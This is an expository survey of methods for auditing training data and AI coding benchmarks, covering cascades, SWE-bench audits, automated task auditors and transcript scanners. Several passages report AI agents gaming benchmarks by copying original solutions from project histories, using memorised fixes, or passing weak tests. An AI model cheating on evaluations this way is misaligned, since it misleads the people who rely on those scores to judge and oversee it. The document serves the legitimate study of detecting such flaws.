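Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Excluding a biological category is easier to describe and check than excluding "dangerous" text, because databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from. Such a filter could still miss sequences with wrong or missing labels, and finding them would again require checking a sample of the data it kept.

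### Two earlier audits

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit that searched for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. He narrowed the search partly by using LAION's own scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then used PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He found further candidates with a classifier and by searching for similar images. Because possessing such images is illegal, organisations with the authority to examine them, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, did the final checks.

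The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The rest were neither confirmed nor cleared. The true total was probably higher than either figure, because many links no longer worked, the fingerprint databases were incomplete and some illegal images would have had low unsafe scores.

LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. That is more than twice the number confirmed in the original audit, although some of the additional links may have been among those Thiel suspected but had not confirmed. O'Brien and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that harmful material remains in training data.

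The other early example is a search for benchmark questions in training data. Training on these questions can make a model seem more capable than it is. Developers usually search for exact or nearly exact copies, which can miss reworded or translated questions. Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a 13-billion-parameter model could match GPT-4 on popular benchmarks after training on reworded test questions.

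The "LLM decontaminator" is a two-tier cascade. The first tier represents every text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and retrieves the few training items closest to each test question. The second tier asks a strong language model whether any of these items is a reworded version of the question. The tool found matches for 8–18% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in two widely used training collections.

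The number of calls to the strong model depends on the size of the benchmark, not the training data. With five candidates per problem, checking HumanEval takes 820 calls, or about $8 at $0.01 per call, so most of the cost is likely to be in the first tier, which processes the whole training collection. The cascade misses a reworded copy of a problem if the first tier doesn't rank it among the top five candidates. An auditor can test for this by retrieving 50 candidates instead of five for a random sample of problems and counting the new matches the strong model finds.

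## Cascades applied to benchmarks and evaluation outputs

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of tasks, while a training dataset can have millions of documents, so an auditor can put far more effort into checking each task. The auditor can look for two kinds of defect. A task defect, such as a test that rejects correct answers, can affect every model that attempts the task. An output defect, such as a wrong grade or a run in which the model cheated, affects a single result.

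### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. A model receives a description of a change and edits the code, and hidden tests check the edit. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

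The audit was a one-sided cascade that ended in two parallel reviews:

| Stage | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screen | 731 | 286 flagged |
| Review A: investigating agents, then a researcher | The 286 flagged | 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks) |
| Review B: five engineers per task | The same 286 | 249 broken (34.1% of all tasks) |

The screen used each task's instructions and tests, along with some models' attempts. In review A, agents built on the coding tool Codex examined each flagged task with access to the project's code. They could run the tests and check whether conventions in nearby files clarified an instruction that looked vague. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and gave the verdict. The agents did not clear any tasks themselves, so this tier sped up the researcher's work without reducing the number of tasks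 to judge.

Review B took at least 1,430 individual judgements. The engineers formed an opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the screen's analysis. Disagreements and doubtful cases went to a further review.

The researcher confirmed that 200 of the 286 flagged tasks were broken, which gives the screen a precision of 70%. The engineers confirmed 249, which gives 87%. The two reviews must therefore have agreed on at least 163 broken tasks (200 + 249 − 286). OpenAI also reports a 74% overlap between the types of fault that the agents chose and the engineers' judgements, but this does not measure how often the reviews agreed on which tasks were broken. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) in the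 researcher's review.

"Not broken" was not the most common label for any flagged task, yet the engineers' count leaves out 37 of the 286. OpenAI does not explain why, but those tasks may have had low severity ratings or no clear majority.

The engineers' count may also be too high. The screen had already flagged every task they received, and they could read its analysis before choosing a label. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called an ordinary task broken.

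### The 445 tasks that neither review covered

OpenAI reports no check of the 445 tasks that the screen cleared. The 30% estimate lies between the two reviews' figures, so it implicitly assumes that all or nearly all of the cleared tasks are sound. The table shows how the total changes if some of them are broken too.

| Broken among the 445 cleared tasks | Whole benchmark, with the researcher's count | Whole benchmark, with the engineers' count |
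|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 34% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 46% |

An elusion sample of 60 random cleared tasks, each reviewed by five engineers, would have added only 300 judgements, about a fifth of what the campaign already needed. If the engineers found no broken tasks, we could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the cleared tasks were broken, which would add no more than three percentage points to the total.

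They would probably find something. The screen relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that checks too little produces fewer failures. The agents also reported this fault less than half as often as the engineers did, so an automated screen may well overlook it too.

A model can pass a "broken" task. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587 tasks. The researcher counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the researcher's count or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests could account for many of those passes, but they were the main fault in only about 30 and 69 tasks, respectively. The model probably passed some of the others by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the original solution or copying it.

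The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

### Repeated failure as the screen

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit that used a model's results as the screen. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. The audit covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

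The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82:

- In 49, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. The reference solution for one task fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
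- The other seven had various other faults.

If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. The total could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Applying the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark would give about 297 flawed tasks, which is probably far too many because the screen selected tasks that were likely to be flawed.

The 16.4% also does not show that SWE-bench Verified is a better benchmark than SWE-bench Pro, because one audit sent 28% of the tasks to reviewers, the other sent 39%, and the two audits chose those tasks in different ways.

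Looking for tasks that models repeatedly fail is a reasonable way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it misses tests that accept wrong ones. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the test checks only the sorting. A model that ignores the duplicates will pass on all 64 attempts, so the task will look like one of the easiest in the benchmark. To find such faults, an auditor has to review some tasks that models always pass, or write incomplete solutions and see whether the tests reject them.

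*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yu and colleagues that found insufficient tests in 26 tasks, or 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Some of these may be among the 82 flawed tasks, so the two studies together point to between 82 and 108.

Memorised solutions can hide defects from the same screen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that introduced it. If the auditors had screened with GPT-5.2, many of those 31 tasks might have looked sound.

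When an auditor corrects a score by removing the flawed tasks, the result depends on how many of those tasks the model had passed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Removing the 82 flawed tasks would raise it to about 97% if the model had failed all of them, but only to about 89% if it had passed 31.

The screen also takes a lot of compute unless a developer has already run the attempts for another purpose, because 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks add up to 32,000 runs.

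### Automated benchmark auditors

Alternatively, a language model can read the task itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that does this with one model call per task. The model receives the instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment description, and checks them for contradictions. BenchGuard also runs simple programmed checks. In one task, it found that the instructions required chemical formulas in a standard notation, while the grading script looked for drug names.

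Wang and colleagues' tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses agents instead of a single call. One agent collects a task's files, and another inspects them with command-line tools. The tool can work from the task's files alone, or also read records of models attempting the task.

The table compares the two tools when Claude Opus 4.6 is the auditing model. A match means the tool identified the same underlying problem that people had corrected or confirmed.

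| Benchmark | Known defects | BenchGuard matched | Auto Benchmark Audit matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIXBench (biology data analysis, 50 tasks) | 24 | 13 (54%) | 15 (63%) |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 12 | 10 (83%) | 10 (83%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 21 | Not tested | 14 (67%) |

The ScienceAgentBench figures are weak evidence about recall. BenchGuard's own audits found the 12 known defects, which the benchmark's developers then confirmed, so the total leaves out any defect that BenchGuard missed. The other two benchmarks provide a fairer test because people had fixed their defects independently, though those people may also have missed some.

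Incomplete lists of defects make precision look too low. On BIXBench, 39% of BenchGuard's findings on tasks with known defects exactly matched a known defect, compared with 50% for Auto Benchmark Audit. But some of the unmatched findings were real defects. In one task, the reference solution left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models Tu and colleagues tested detected this, but the experts who had revised the benchmark did not mark it as a fault.

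Checking findings by hand gives a better estimate. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of their tool's major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. With a sample of that size, the true share of fully correct findings could plausibly range from about 60% to 83%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tool could also read records of attempts at the tasks, 23 of 25 major findings were fully correct.

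Wang and colleagues then ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13% for mathematics to 42% for safety and alignment, where grading often relies on rubrics and model judges. If only 73% of the flagged tasks are defective, the overall rate drops to 19%. If the tool also misses a third of the defective tasks, as it missed a third of the defects on Terminal-Bench 2, the rate rises to 28%. The two corrections nearly cancel, but both are based on a handful of benchmarks and may not apply to the rest.

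The study suggests that auditors would miss many major problems if they tried to save money by reading the task files first and examining the records of attempts only for tasks that look suspicious. On the benchmarks that the researchers audited both ways, reading the files alone recovered only about 53% of the major problems found with the records. Some faults, such as a tool that stops working halfway through, leave no sign in the task's files.

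### Pooling five models

Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on the 50 BIXBench tasks with five different models:

| Auditing model | Defects matched, of 24 | Findings to review | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

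Pooling five models raised recall to 83%, from 54% for the best single model. If the models had missed defects independently, the pool should have found about 23 of the 24. It found 20, so the models missed some of the same defects, but their errors overlapped far less than those of the judges that almost always repeated each other's confident errors. Pooling is therefore worth trying in a first tier, where any defect that one model catches can still reach a reviewer.

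Reviewing the findings costs far more than running the models. Adding the other four models to Opus cost $8.40 and found seven more defects, or $1.20 each. It also produced 317 more findings, which would cost $1,268 to review at $4 each, or about $181 per extra defect. Many of the findings are duplicates, because a problem is counted once for each model that reports it, so merging them before review would save money.

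Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched no expert revision. That is about 13 seconds per finding, enough to set aside minor remarks and repeats but not to investigate a doubtful case. They identified 24 strong candidates, which fell into five groups of problems.

BenchGuard also gives each finding a confidence score and hides findings that score below 0.3. Because these scores are not calibrated, an auditor who wants to review only the most confident findings would need a labelled sample to choose the threshold.

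### Searching transcripts for flawed runs

A benchmark result can be worthless even when the task is sound. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from a project's history instead of solving the task. Tests will usually accept a copied solution, so the auditor has to look at the transcript.

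Agent transcripts can be too long for people to read in bulk. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model "scanners" that look for four problems: access to the correct answer, an unclear answer format, answers that are easy to guess, and broken tools. Each scanner grades a transcript from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or 3 counts as a flag.

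The study is unusual because people also checked transcripts that the scanners had not flagged. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts. They corrected for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting. The table shows how much this correction changed the apparent recall of the scanners that used GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Caught among reviewed transcripts | Recall before weighting | Recall after weighting (95% interval) | Precision after weighting |
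|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 52 of 62 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) | 39% |
| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) | 37% |
| Easily guessed answer | 18 of 19 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) | 62% |
| Broken tools | 9 of 10 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) | 16% |

The scanner for unclear formats caught 14 of the 20 problems that people confirmed and missed six. The six missed problems came from a much larger pool of unflagged transcripts, and each represented about seven times as many transcripts as a problem the scanner caught. Recall calculated from the raw counts would be 70%, nearly three times the recall after weighting each problem by the number of transcripts it represented.

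Even the weighted figures may be too favourable, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output when they graded these transcripts. The figures are also based on few confirmed problems. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed cases for each scanner, but if 10% of transcripts have a problem, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100.

When a flag from either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was enough to flag a transcript, recall for unclear formats rose from 25% to 61%, while precision fell from 37% to 30%. Recall for the other three problems rose by five points or less.

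Many false alarms came from scanners that lacked information about how a benchmark was meant to work. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because installing them is part of the task, but the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing packages as a broken tool. In another benchmark, a simulated customer talks to the agent, and the same scanner flagged the customer's ordinary messages as leaked answers. A short description of the benchmark in the scanner's prompt might prevent such errors.

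The scanners also found problems that the tests could not reveal. In one SWE-bench Verified run, an agent searched the project's history, opened the original fix and reproduced it, including the comments. But a scanner can only catch what appears in the transcript. When the researchers gave models the correct solution, the transcripts rarely showed clear signs that the models had used it, and the models often worked through the task honestly.

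Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 human reviews or 120 scanner reviews are enough to show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts have a given problem, provided that no review finds a case. They assume that people catch 80% of problems and scanners catch 50%. The scanner for unclear formats, which has 25% recall in the table, would need about 240 reviews.

### Runs that the benchmark wrongly failed

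Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error, in which a benchmark fails a run that deserved to pass. They audited 150 recorded failures by agents operating websites or desktop software. In 16, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In another seven, the task was impossible or the environment did not work. Altogether, 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%), and another five runs were unclear.

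Some of the errors were simple. In one task, an agent failed even though it correctly listed five book recommendations. Another task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

The audit was itself a cascade. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately judged all 150 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46, the audit used the models' shared verdict.

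| Raters compared | Runs | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models | 150 | 92.7% | 0.71 |
| The two human groups | 104 | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| One human group and one model | 104 | 76.0–81.7% | 0.19–0.32 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because the 104 runs include every run on which the models disagreed. Still, the figures show that agreement between two models is weak evidence that people would agree with them. The models gave different verdicts on only 11 runs, and their other 63 disagreements were about why an agent had failed. Each human group's verdicts differed from each model's on at least 19 runs, so on at least eight runs each group must have rejected a verdict that the models shared.

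If people had objected to the 46 unreviewed verdicts at a similar rate, about four of them would be in doubt. Even so, a rule that referred runs to people only when the models disagreed about the verdict would have referred just 11 runs. An auditor who uses such a rule should also have people check a random sample of the runs on which the models agree, as Dong and colleagues did.

The two human groups also disagreed. On the 104 runs, one group judged that 20.2% of the failure verdicts were wrong, and the other 13.5%. Without screenshots, both models flagged fewer runs as wrongly rejected. One model's count fell from 14 to eight, and the other's from ten to six. A first tier that reads only the text of a transcript would miss many of these errors.

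### From a flag to a changed score

After flagging a result, an auditor still has to decide what to do with the score. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents fix software bugs over several turns of conversation with a simulated user. The benchmark runs its tests after every turn. A Judge model then writes a verdict, which a Reviewer model from a different company can rewrite before it takes effect. A model's reading of the code counts only where the tests leave a question open, so an objection from either model cannot by itself overrule a test result.

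The Reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the Judge's decisions. The Reviewer can also be wrong, so this figure is not the Judge's error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the decisions it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. The two models took turns as Judge and Reviewer, so the difference could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was the stricter reviewer or that Claude Opus 5 was the weaker judge.

UserSWE can also rewrite tests that are too strict. If an agent's solution seems correct but fails a test tied to the original programmer's choices, the framework can propose a new version of the test. The agent gets credit only if its solution passes the new test and the unrepaired code still fails it. In one case, the original test looked for a battery-level function under a particular name, but the agent had named it differently. The rewritten test accepted the agent's name and kept all the checks on the function's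 results. Of these rewrite requests, 51.2% succeeded.

The same caution makes sense for cheating flags. The GPT-5.4 scanner for detecting access to the answer had a precision of 39%, so cancelling every result it flagged would remove about three sound results for every two flawed ones. Its flags are better treated as a reason to review the run. The auditor can then look for evidence, such as a command that opened the original solution, and rerun the task with the project's history removed.

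### How auditing only the failures inflates a score

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, and they note that the audit gives no information about wrong passes. Similarly, UserSWE's rewritten tests can turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse, so corrections of this kind can only raise a score.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and the benchmark records 60 passes and 40 failures. Six of the 40 failures (15%, about the rate in the computer-use audit) should have been recorded as passes. Nine of the passes are also wrong, because a test checked too little or the model copied the answer. The true score is 60 + 6 − 9 = 57.

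| Results audited | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 |
| Failures only | +6 | 66 |
| Passes only | −9 | 51 |
| Both | +6 and −9 | 57 |

The failures-only audit corrects six real errors but makes the score less accurate. The original score was three points too high because six wrong failures partly offset nine wrong passes. After the audit, only the wrong passes remain, so the score is nine points too high.

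Removing faulty tasks instead of regrading them has a similar effect. If the auditor drops the six wrongly failed tasks, the score is 60 out of 94, or 64%. Also dropping the nine wrongly passed tasks makes it 51 out of 85, or 60%. Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks flagged by their tool raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Their tool checks for tests that are too lenient as well as too strict, which reduces the risk of inflating the score. The size of the increase still depends on whether it finds both kinds equally well.

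The bias can also hide differences between models. Suppose a second model also had 60 passes and six failures that should have been passes, but had copied 20 of its passing answers. A failures-only audit would give both models a score of 66, although their true scores would be 57 and 46.

Checking a random sample of passes would correct the bias, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the auditor checked 20 of the first model's 60 passes and found three wrong, the best estimate would be nine wrong passes among the 60, with a 95% interval from three to 20. Pooling passes from several models gives a larger sample, which works well for weak tests because they affect every model. Pooling works less well for cheating because some models cheat far more often than others, so each model needs its own sample.
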